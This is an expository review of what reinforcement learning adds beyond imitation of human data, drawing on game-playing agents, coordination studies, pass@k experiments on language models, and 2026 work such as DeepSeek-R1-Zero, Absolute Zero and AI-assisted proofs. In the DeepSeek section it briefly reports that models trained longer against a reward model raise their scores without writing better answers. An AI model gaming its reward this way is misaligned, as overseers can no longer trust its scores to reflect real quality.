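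The paper proves that, for a simplified class of language models, any algorithm must in the worst case draw on the order of $C$ answers from the model, up to a limit set by the penalty, unless it has a sizeable fraction of all possible answers scored. The proof uses a case with a single good answer, which the algorithm doesn't know and the base model rarely produces. The algorithm can keep sampling from the base model until the answer appears, or try different weights until it finds some that make the answer likely, but the number of weights to try grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

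This limit applies to how much text the model must generate, not to how much feedback it needs. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm that generates many answers but sends only the most informative ones for scoring, and the number it sends doesn't depend on $C$. This helps when scoring takes a lot of work, for instance when an expert has to read each answer.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses coverage to explain why pretraining on next-token prediction prepares a model for later training. A low pretraining loss doesn't guarantee good coverage, though. Suppose one human answer in 1,000 uses a method that is the only one that works on harder problems. A model that gives this method a probability of one in a billion has an average loss only about 0.013 higher per answer than a model that gives it the correct probability. But reinforcement learning would need a million times as many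 attempts to find the method. The choice of pretraining text matters for the same reason. In experiments described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), changing the mix of pretraining data changed which behaviours reinforcement learning later amplified.

Experiments with language models support the theory. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded models only for producing a particular quotation. Models that initially gave the quotation too little probability, including the unmodified base version of Qwen3-8B, learned nothing.

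Easier problems, like human data, can help when a model earns no reward. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model to find paths through graphs, a task on which it initially got no answers right. Methods designed to reward partial progress, encourage variety or assign credit more precisely all failed. Adding easier problems to the training set worked without any change to the algorithm, because the model could solve some of them and build up to the hard ones. This approach requires that the task have easier versions and that someone or something can supply them.

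### StarCraft

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and command them in real time. A player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a game of about ten minutes. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first program to reach Grandmaster level, rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes three ways AlphaStar used human games. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, which placed it above 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty when its action probabilities differed from those of the policy it had learned by imitation. In some games, it also received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game,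 such as the order in which a player had constructed the first 20 buildings and units.

The researchers tested what each use contributed in shorter training runs on a single map:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

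Without human games, the program was weaker than the easiest opponent built into StarCraft, which was rated 418. Starting from imitation wasn't enough either, because reinforcement learning then added only 84 points. Adding the penalty that kept the program close to human play raised its rating by another 380 points, equivalent to winning about 90% of games against the version without the penalty.

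Vinyals and colleagues explain why a good starting point may not be enough. Suppose a program has learned to fight well with ground units. If it then builds aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training on the reward returns it to ground units before it learns what aircraft can do. Human players have already worked out how to use aircraft, and the penalty keeps the program from abandoning what it copied from them.

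The runs were too short to prove that StarCraft can't be learned from scratch. In Dota 2, a comparable team game, OpenAI's program beat professionals after training on carefully designed rewards, although its designers also simplified some of the rules. As in driving, people can put their knowledge into the reward instead of supplying demonstrations.

### When there are several ways to cooperate

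StarCraft is difficult because strong strategies are hard to find. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a program doesn't need to know how people play if it can find an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium strategy in such a game also guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. Suppose two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who randomly shows heads half the time wins half the games on average, whoever the opponent is.

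This protection doesn't extend to cooperative games, where a human's mistake hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two simple games. In the competitive one, a program chooses a move that guarantees at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, it chooses a move that leads to 8 points if the human plays well, but it gets only 1 if the human makes a mistake.

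Even a partner who makes no mistakes may follow a different convention. Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor, and each keeps to their own left or right. Both receive 1 if they pass and 0 if they collide:

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. An agent that plays against a copy of itself and keeps left with probability $q$ has an expected reward of

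$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Two copies of the agent pass each other with probability 0.52 when each keeps left with probability $q = 0.6$, and 0.58 when $q = 0.7$, so training raises $q$ until the agent always keeps left. An agent that starts at $q = 0.4$ ends up always keeping right. Both get a perfect score in self-play. But if 90% of people keep left, the first agent will pass them 90% of the time and the second only 10%. More self-play won't help, because the reward doesn't depend on what people do. Watching a few people walk down the corridor would be enough to learn which side to take.

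With ten independent conventions like this, a self-taught agent has a one in 1,024 chance of matching people on all of them. Language is the extreme case, because two agents that invent a code for working together have almost no chance of inventing English.

### Cooking with a partner

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it, and both receive the same reward. One agent trained in self-play and another with a population of agents. A third used reinforcement learning to learn to work with a small network that imitated people. The researchers had trained that network on about half of the roughly 16 human games they had recorded in each kitchen.

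Each of 60 people played with one of the agents. The agent trained with the human imitator scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. It did best in three of the five kitchens. In the remaining two, where the imitator was a poor model of people, it did about as well as the better of the other agents. In some cases, its teams outscored pairs of humans.

The self-play agents' habits explain much of the difference. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as though everyone always went in the same direction for a given part of the task. When a person came the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until the person gave way. In another kitchen, an agent used only the top pot and waited there while its human partner filled the bottom one.

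Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that training with the imitator may have helped whether or not it resembled people, because it behaved more randomly than a self-play agent and so exposed the learner to more situations.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy separates the problem of convention from the problem of search. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and give their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack only if its order exactly matches the attack, so allies have to coordinate. In the *no-press* version, they can't talk. The total score is fixed, but with more than two players, a strategy has no general guarantee of performance, because the others can ally against the player using it.

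Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained DORA, a Diplomacy program, by self-play without human games. They first used a two-player version, in which each player still often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions per turn. Random choices almost never produced good combinations of orders, so DORA took promising combinations and changed the orders of a few neighbouring units. It averaged a score of 78% over 26 games against top human players, after an adjustment for luck. Even an enormous number of possible actions need not make human data necessary if the search method is good enough.

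In a seven-player game among equally strong programs, each averages one seventh of the total score, or 14.3%. A single DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built from human games. A single SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. Both programs scored below 14.3% when outnumbered, which suggests that they had learned different ways of playing.

The researchers then trained DORA again with a different random seed. A single copy from either run scored only 3% to 8% among six copies from the other. Both runs used the same algorithm and no human data, so a lack of human skill can't explain the low scores. The simplest explanation is that chance led the runs to different conventions, as in the corridor. But self-play without human data succeeded in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate.

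*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) introduces Diplodocus, a program that learns from reward but is penalized for departing from a policy that imitates people. The penalty's strength varies during training, so the program encounters both very human-like players and players who mostly pursue reward. In actual games, it chooses its own moves under a weak penalty but plans for other players who may play more like humans.

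In tests, the programs played against a mixed population of other programs and also played 200 games with a pool of 62 people. Each game with people had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program.

| Program | Use of human games | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | not tested |
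| BRBot | Trained against imitators of people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout training | 28% | 27% |

Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo rating among the 43 participants who had played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were about 4 percentage points for most of the programs, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people or than BRBot, though its advantage over DORA is much clearer.

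DNVI shows again that starting from human play can help little by itself. During training, the moves of both DNVI and DORA became less like those in recorded human games, while Diplodocus-High became stronger and still predicted human moves well. AlphaStar also gained much more from a lasting penalty for departing from human play than from reinforcement learning that only began with imitation. The penalty preserved strategies that AlphaStar might not have rediscovered. In Diplomacy, a similar penalty also preserved habits that were useful because human players shared them.

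### Replacing human partners with varied ones

An agent that can recognise its partner's convention and adapt may not need to know in advance which one people use. In the corridor, it could train with some partners who keep left and others who keep right, and learn to watch which way each one starts to move.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested a method called Fictitious Co-Play in the game Overcooked. They trained 32 partners separately by self-play, so that each could settle on its own conventions. They saved a copy of each partner at the start of training, halfway to its final reward and at the end, which gave 96 partners of different skill. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them. The partners no longer learned, so the agent had to adapt to them.

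In games with 114 people, this agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model that imitates people. The participants also preferred it as a partner. Self-play agents that learn together tend to adopt the same habits, which may be why ordinary population training did worse.

The agent needed to train with partners of varied skill. When paired with a model of human players, it delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if it had trained solely with fully trained partners. With partners who acted at random, the same change in training cut deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0. Part of what the agent needed to learn about people was therefore that they are sometimes slow or make mistakes, and it could learn this from half-trained programs. This supports the alternative explanation that Carroll and colleagues had considered for their own results.

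Human data could still have further value despite this comparison. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of that data to train the imitator, so a better imitator might have produced a better agent. They also warn that complex games might need an unrealistically large number of partners. Bakhtin and colleagues similarly noted in 2022 that nobody had shown that methods without human data could compete with people in large cooperative games.

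Another approach deliberately makes the partners' conventions differ. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) paired an agent trained this way with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only agent to score significantly above the average for people paired with an expert human partner, though the evidence was weak ($p = 0.045$).

Training partners that all pursue the same reward may not represent what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play added onions anyway, producing mixed soups that were worth nothing. Training with partners who prefer tomatoes could teach the agent to help, but only if its designers thought to include them.

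## What reinforcement learning adds to an imitation-trained language model

In StarCraft and Diplomacy, programs did best when they were trained to maximize reward with a penalty for departing from human play. Developers often train language models with the same kind of penalty. A short formula gives the best policy that this training could reach.

### The reweighting formula

Let $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ be the model at the start of reinforcement learning, $y$ a complete answer to some prompt and $r(y)$ its reward. Training seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

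$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ scales the probabilities so that they sum to one. To check this, one can rewrite the objective as $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it falls to zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

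*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the initial expectation and the reward as evidence. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), this interpretation applies to training on both human preferences and checkable answers, which differ only in where the reward comes from.

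Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Each correct answer then gains a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,026, over each wrong one. If the base model answers correctly 0.1% of the time, the best policy does so with probability

$$\frac{0.001 \times 22{,}026}{0.001 \times 22{,}026 + 0.999} \approx 0.96$$

If the base model's probability is $10^{-50}$, the result is about $2 \times 10^{-46}$, still effectively zero. With $\beta$ below about 0.0087, the formula gives even that answer a probability above one half. But training would never reach that probability, because the model would never produce the answer and so would never be rewarded for it.

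The formula also implies that human habits should survive wherever they don't affect the reward. It multiplies the probabilities of two correct answers by the same factor, so if the base model writes a familiar kind of proof nine times as often as a strange one, the best policy does too.

In practice, reinforcement learning does little to stop a model from losing variety, for two reasons. First, many developers drop the penalty that protects variety when they use RLVR. Second, even with the penalty, the divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$ runs in the opposite direction from the one in pretraining, so it doesn't force the model to cover every answer. A policy that leaves out answers making up half of the probability in $\pi^*$ loses only $0.69\beta$, or 0.07 of a reward in the example.

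### Counting the gain in bits

Byrnes illustrates the relative contributions of the training stages in *Foom & Doom 2* with the probability that a model answers a request for a difficult proof correctly. The figures are invented. One can convert them to bits, where each bit is a doubling of the probability:

| After this stage | Probability of a correct proof | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | $10^{-50}$ | |
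| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 bits |
| Training on preferences | 1% | 3 bits |
| RL with verifiable rewards | 30% | 5 bits |

On these figures, pretraining supplies 95% of the bits. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly favours some pretrained patterns over others and doesn't build new ones from scratch. He adds that this might change if developers scale up reinforcement learning enough.

Bits don't measure how hard something is to learn or how useful it is. A model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 156 bits to get ten particular tokens right, so learning a ten-token legal disclaimer would count for as much as everything pretraining contributes to the proof. The first 5 bits would raise the probability of a correct proof from $10^{-50}$ to about $3 \times 10^{-49}$, which makes no practical difference, while the last 5 turn a model that fails 99 times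 in 100 into one that a mathematician might use.

### Base models catch up after many attempts

With real models, researchers can ask whether the base model could already solve the problems that its RL-trained version solves. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a certain problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

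$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and problems with pictures. The RL-trained models were better when they had one attempt or a few, but the earlier versions caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

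| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256 if it makes the model reliable on some problems and unable to solve others. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

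The two models also solved mostly the same problems. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the base model solved 23 with repeated attempts. The RL-trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of these.

Yue and colleagues also measured the probability of the trained model's answers under the base model, and found that they were about as probable as the answers the base model was already likely to give. They concluded that the reasoning in those answers was already present in the base model. This is weaker evidence, partly because it comes from two problems. The measure also averages over every token, so a few improbable but decisive tokens hardly affect it. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single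 token with a probability of one in 10,000 under the base model would change the measure by less than 1%.

Reinforcement learning may have raised pass@1 partly by teaching the models to present answers in the form that the checker accepts, rather than by improving their reasoning. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and these models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical replies.

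Imitation extended what a model could solve. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned partly from reward, so this result doesn't show that imitation is the original source of new reasoning.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Ordinary RLVR lowered the average pass@256 of five models by 0.5 percentage points. They attribute this to rare rewards, since a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail.

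To remedy this, the researchers added a little imitation. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model rarely or never solved, trained it on a teacher model's solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Imitation helped the model start solving the hard problems, and reinforcement learning made it solve them more reliably. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models.

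### Borrowing a few of the trained model's words

Another way to find out what reinforcement learning adds is to give parts of it to the base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with RLVR. The training raised the share of correct attempts on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They ran both models side by side on the same growing answer. Where the two models had the same most likely next token, the base model sampled a token as usual. Where they differed, the answer took the RL model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions, and it recovered 90.5% of the gain. The researchers also tried simpler changes:

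| What wrote the answer | Correct attempts |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice where the two differed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the RL model's choice where the two differed | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

The RL model almost always began with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. That figure is uncertain because the base model's score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. Still, an opening word may plausibly matter. In the training text, writers who begin this way may be more likely to work through a problem carefully, so the word could move the model towards imitating a careful writer, as "teh" moved it towards imitating a careless one.

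The later choices contributed more, and simple rules did not reproduce them. The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but a rule that forced the base model to write "Wait" at certain points cut its score to 4.5%. In one successful answer, the borrowed "Wait" came after a total and led to a check for double counting, whereas a rule inserts the word whether or not there is anything to check. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. The RL model had learned which word to write at which moment, which is harder to copy than writing "Wait" often.

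The four per cent amounted to about 240 borrowed tokens in each successful answer to the hardest problems. Each borrowed token became part of the text that the base model continued, and the answers grew to nearly twice their usual length. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning changed relatively few decisions, but not that those decisions were easy to learn, since the researchers needed the RL model at every step to find them.

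The same study tested the idea that reinforcement learning only makes likely answers more likely. The researchers sampled answers from the base model in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. In the reweighting formula, this is equivalent to rewarding answers for being probable instead of correct. For three models, this sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on a set of easier problems, but it brought no consistent improvement on AIME problems. It also left more answers unfinished, which makes the test imperfect. Still, the result suggests that the reward supplied information about which answers were right that the base model's probabilities did not contain.

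### New combinations of old skills

Making each step more reliable can greatly increase how often a model solves long problems. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, its chance of solving the problem is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the chance becomes $0.7^5$, or about 17%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by strengthening existing ones.

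They tested the idea on four artificial rule systems, including one for encrypted directions and one for knitting instructions. They rewarded the models only for single operations, then tested them on problems that combined two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, and the average success rate on these was about 60%. A model's accuracy on the separate steps also predicted its accuracy on the whole problem, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

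The models never practised the combined problems, so the reward could not have selected ready-made solutions to them. But 128 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. In the five-step example, a model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Wang, Li and colleagues treat such a problem as beyond the model's ability, while Yue and colleagues would count a success on the thousandth attempt as evidence that the ability was already there. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether the ability is new even if they agreed on every probability.

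The argument that reinforcement learning adds a new ability is stronger for long tasks. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Running the first model 38,000 times on a week of office work would be impractical, and in many tasks a failed attempt does damage that no later success can undo.

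Training on single steps also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously done well, while the Qwen models declined much less. This supports the explanation that reinforcement learning can raise a model's average by making it better at some problems and worse at others, as in the two-problem example above.

### Gains at the edge of a model's ability

Nobody outside a company knows exactly what text its models were pretrained on, which weakens experiments on commercial models. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining small models on arithmetic stories they had generated themselves, each requiring 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if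 every step was right.

On problems of the lengths used in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had also found. But when the models practised on longer problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose both on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model could hardly solve at all. Practice on problems that were too easy or too hard worked less well.

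The models also needed some experience of a subject before reinforcement learning could transfer a skill to it. During pretraining, they learned to solve long problems set in one kind of story, and the researchers varied how many very short problems they saw in another kind. When the short problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the models did not learn to solve long problems in the second kind of story through reinforcement learning. When the share was 1%, they did, even for problems with 20 operations.

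Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that this reconciles the conflicting studies. Pretraining covers mathematics and code well, so a base model given enough attempts already solves most of the test problems. This explains only part of the disagreement. Qwen2.5-7B left 31% of the competition problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and reinforcement learning didn't reduce that share, though there was plenty of room to improve. The choice of practice problems probably matters too.

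### What pass@k can and cannot settle

If a base model solves a problem by valid reasoning in a realistic number of attempts, then reinforcement learning did not create its ability to solve that problem. Yue and colleagues used pass@k to show this for many problems. Pass@k can't show that reinforcement learning did create an ability, because a base model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. With unlimited attempts, even a model that typed at random would eventually solve every problem. A useful test therefore has to ask whether the base model can solve a problem within a stated number of attempts.

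Lucky guesses complicate the mathematics results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that looked easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining ones. The base model had solved seven of these. It used valid reasoning at least once on five of them and never on a sixth, while the seventh was unclear. Lucky guesses are less of a problem for code, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance.

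A high pass@k is also useful only to someone who can recognise the correct answer. A person who receives 256 different solutions and can't check them is hardly better off than with one. The RL-trained model has partly learned from a checker to choose correct answers itself, so it can help where no checker is available, a benefit that pass@k doesn't measure.

Finally, pass@k depends on both the model and how it is sampled. In the token-borrowing experiment, the base model solved 61.6% of AIME problems in 256 attempts and the RL model solved 61.4%. When the base model used the RL model's choices at a few positions, it solved 67.5%. That improvement was statistically significant compared with the RL model, but not quite significant compared with the base model alone. Zhang, Lu and colleagues point out that the RL model's decisions can therefore be more useful than its own pass@256 suggests.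 They don't claim that the RL model had found reasoning unavailable to the base model, which a mixture of the two models couldn't show.

### Mathematical discoveries in autumn 2026

These experiments mostly use small models and problems with known answers. The strongest systems have since solved problems whose answers nobody knew. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow and expressed its results fully in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) also reports that hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress he and Levent Alpöge had made, which built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started.

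Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November. Several independent programs checked it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

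No human text contained these proofs, so models trained by both imitation and reward can do more than repeat their training data. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who compared particular models with their own base versions. It is also compatible with Byrnes's view that most of the useful patterns come from pretraining, because a new proof can combine familiar steps in a new order. Anthropic described an earlier result of Claude's, which came from an unsuccessful attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

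People contributed to the proof directly as well as through the model's training text. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that the method should generalise to making AI very good at anything one can definitely test. If so, checkable rewards may matter more than human examples. But the proof alone can't show this, because the model had also learned from centuries of human number theory.

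Checking can also help after training has ended. Suppose a model writes each line of a 17-million-line proof correctly with 99.99% probability. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly is about $10^{-738}$, so no feasible number of complete attempts would be enough. If Lean rejects each faulty line as it appears and the model can repair it, the model needs to make only about 1,700 repairs. To measure how much reinforcement learning contributed to the discovery, researchers would therefore have to give the base version of the same model the same guidance, checker and amount of computation.

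## How much human text reinforcement learning still needs

Removing human data from a language model's training, one kind at a time, is another way to find out what reinforcement learning can do by itself. Researchers have trained models without demonstrations of reasoning, then without human-written problems, and, on a small scale, without human text.

### Training without demonstrations of reasoning

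DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, write that they skipped this step because they suspected human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The researchers used a short template to instruct the model to reason before answering. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded it for correct results and for the right format.

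Over about 5.3 million attempts, the model's share of correct answers on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem gave 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although the reward depended only on the result and the format.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. The table compares the versions on mathematics and a test of following instructions.

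| Version | AIME 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| R1 after imitating the examples | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The additional human data made the model much better at doing what users asked but hardly better at mathematics. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero scored higher than the final R1, 75.8% to 71.5%.

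R1-Zero still depended heavily on human text. DeepSeek had pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, and text on that scale contains many worked solutions. The experiment therefore removed human reasoning only from post-training. The base model could already solve some AIME problems, so it could earn rewards from the start. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have great potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation bring it out.

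For tasks without a reliable checker, such as writing, DeepSeek still used human annotation. It also limited reinforcement learning on these tasks to a few hundred steps, because a model trained for longer tends to get higher scores from the reward model without writing better answers.

### Training without human-written problems

R1-Zero practised on questions that people had collected. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own. The same network plays two roles, a proposer that invents programming tasks and a solver that attempts them:

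1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input for it.
2. Python runs the program to get the correct output. The system discards programs that crash, use unsafe packages or give different outputs when run twice.
3. The solver sees part of the task and works out the rest.
4. Python checks the solution, and training updates the network on the rewards for both roles.

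Suppose the program reverses a list and deletes the first item, so that [4, 7, 9] becomes [7, 4]. The solver might have to predict the output, find an input that produces [7, 4], or write the program from a short description and several example inputs and outputs. In the last case, Python tests the solver's program on examples the solver wasn't given.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If it succeeds in a fraction $s$ of its attempts at a task, the proposer earns

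$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer gets a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.25 for one it gets right six times. It gets no reward for impossible tasks or tasks the solver always gets right. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder tasks, much as opponents get harder in self-play at Go.

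The researchers supplied a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it was trained only on code.

The best earlier model in the comparison, trained on 57,000 human-collected problems, scored 48.6. But that model started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero scored only about 46.8 when it started from the same version. Self-written problems were therefore roughly as useful as human-collected ones, but not clearly better.

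The gain also depended on what the model had learned in pretraining. Absolute Zero added 13.2 points to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, 5.7 to a 3-billion-parameter one and 3.2 to Llama 3.1 8B. A network with random weights could hardly have begun this training, because it can't write a working Python program.

*LongZero* (2026) describes several successors, including R-Zero, in which a challenger and a solver improve together, and versions for games and for agents. Self-written problems may not be enough for lasting progress. *SPADE* (2026) reports that a later method kept improving after R-Zero levelled off, by basing its problems on a collection of pretraining knowledge.

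### Replacing human text with generated data

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed human text as well. They began with two transformers with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator wrote programs in a minimal programming language, and the learner trained on the output of those programs with the ordinary next-token loss. Every string of instructions in this language is a valid program, so even an untrained generator produces something the learner can train on.

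Reinforcement learning trains the generator, but choosing its reward was difficult. If the generator were rewarded for unpredictable output, it could produce random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program when learning from its output would move the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. Random bytes score poorly because they push the weights in no consistent direction, and output the learner has already mastered scores poorly because it hardly moves them.

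The learner trained on up to 34.36 billion self-generated tokens. With more computation, it became steadily better at predicting English text, code, images, speech and music, although it had never trained on any of them. Progress was much slower when the programs came from a fixed random distribution instead of a trained generator. The transfer is plausible because many kinds of data contain repeated, copied and nested patterns. A model that has learned to predict repeated patterns will predict a character's name better the second time it appears in a novel.

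Cowsik and colleagues did use some natural data, web text and DNA, to choose settings such as the learning rate. They also trained on less than a four-hundredth as many tokens as were used in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, and each token was a single byte. More fundamentally, they aim to teach structure that is independent of particular facts and symbols. Programs of this kind can teach a model that words recur, but not what those words mean or which city is the capital of France.

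Other researchers use generated data only as preparation for human text. Lee, Han and colleagues (*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, 2026) generated data from grids of cells in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Every sequence followed a new random rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids. The researchers trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of this data before ordinary pretraining. For most of the models, this reduced the final loss on human text by about 0.04 to 0.06 per token. It helped more than first training on an extra 1.6 billion tokens of human text.

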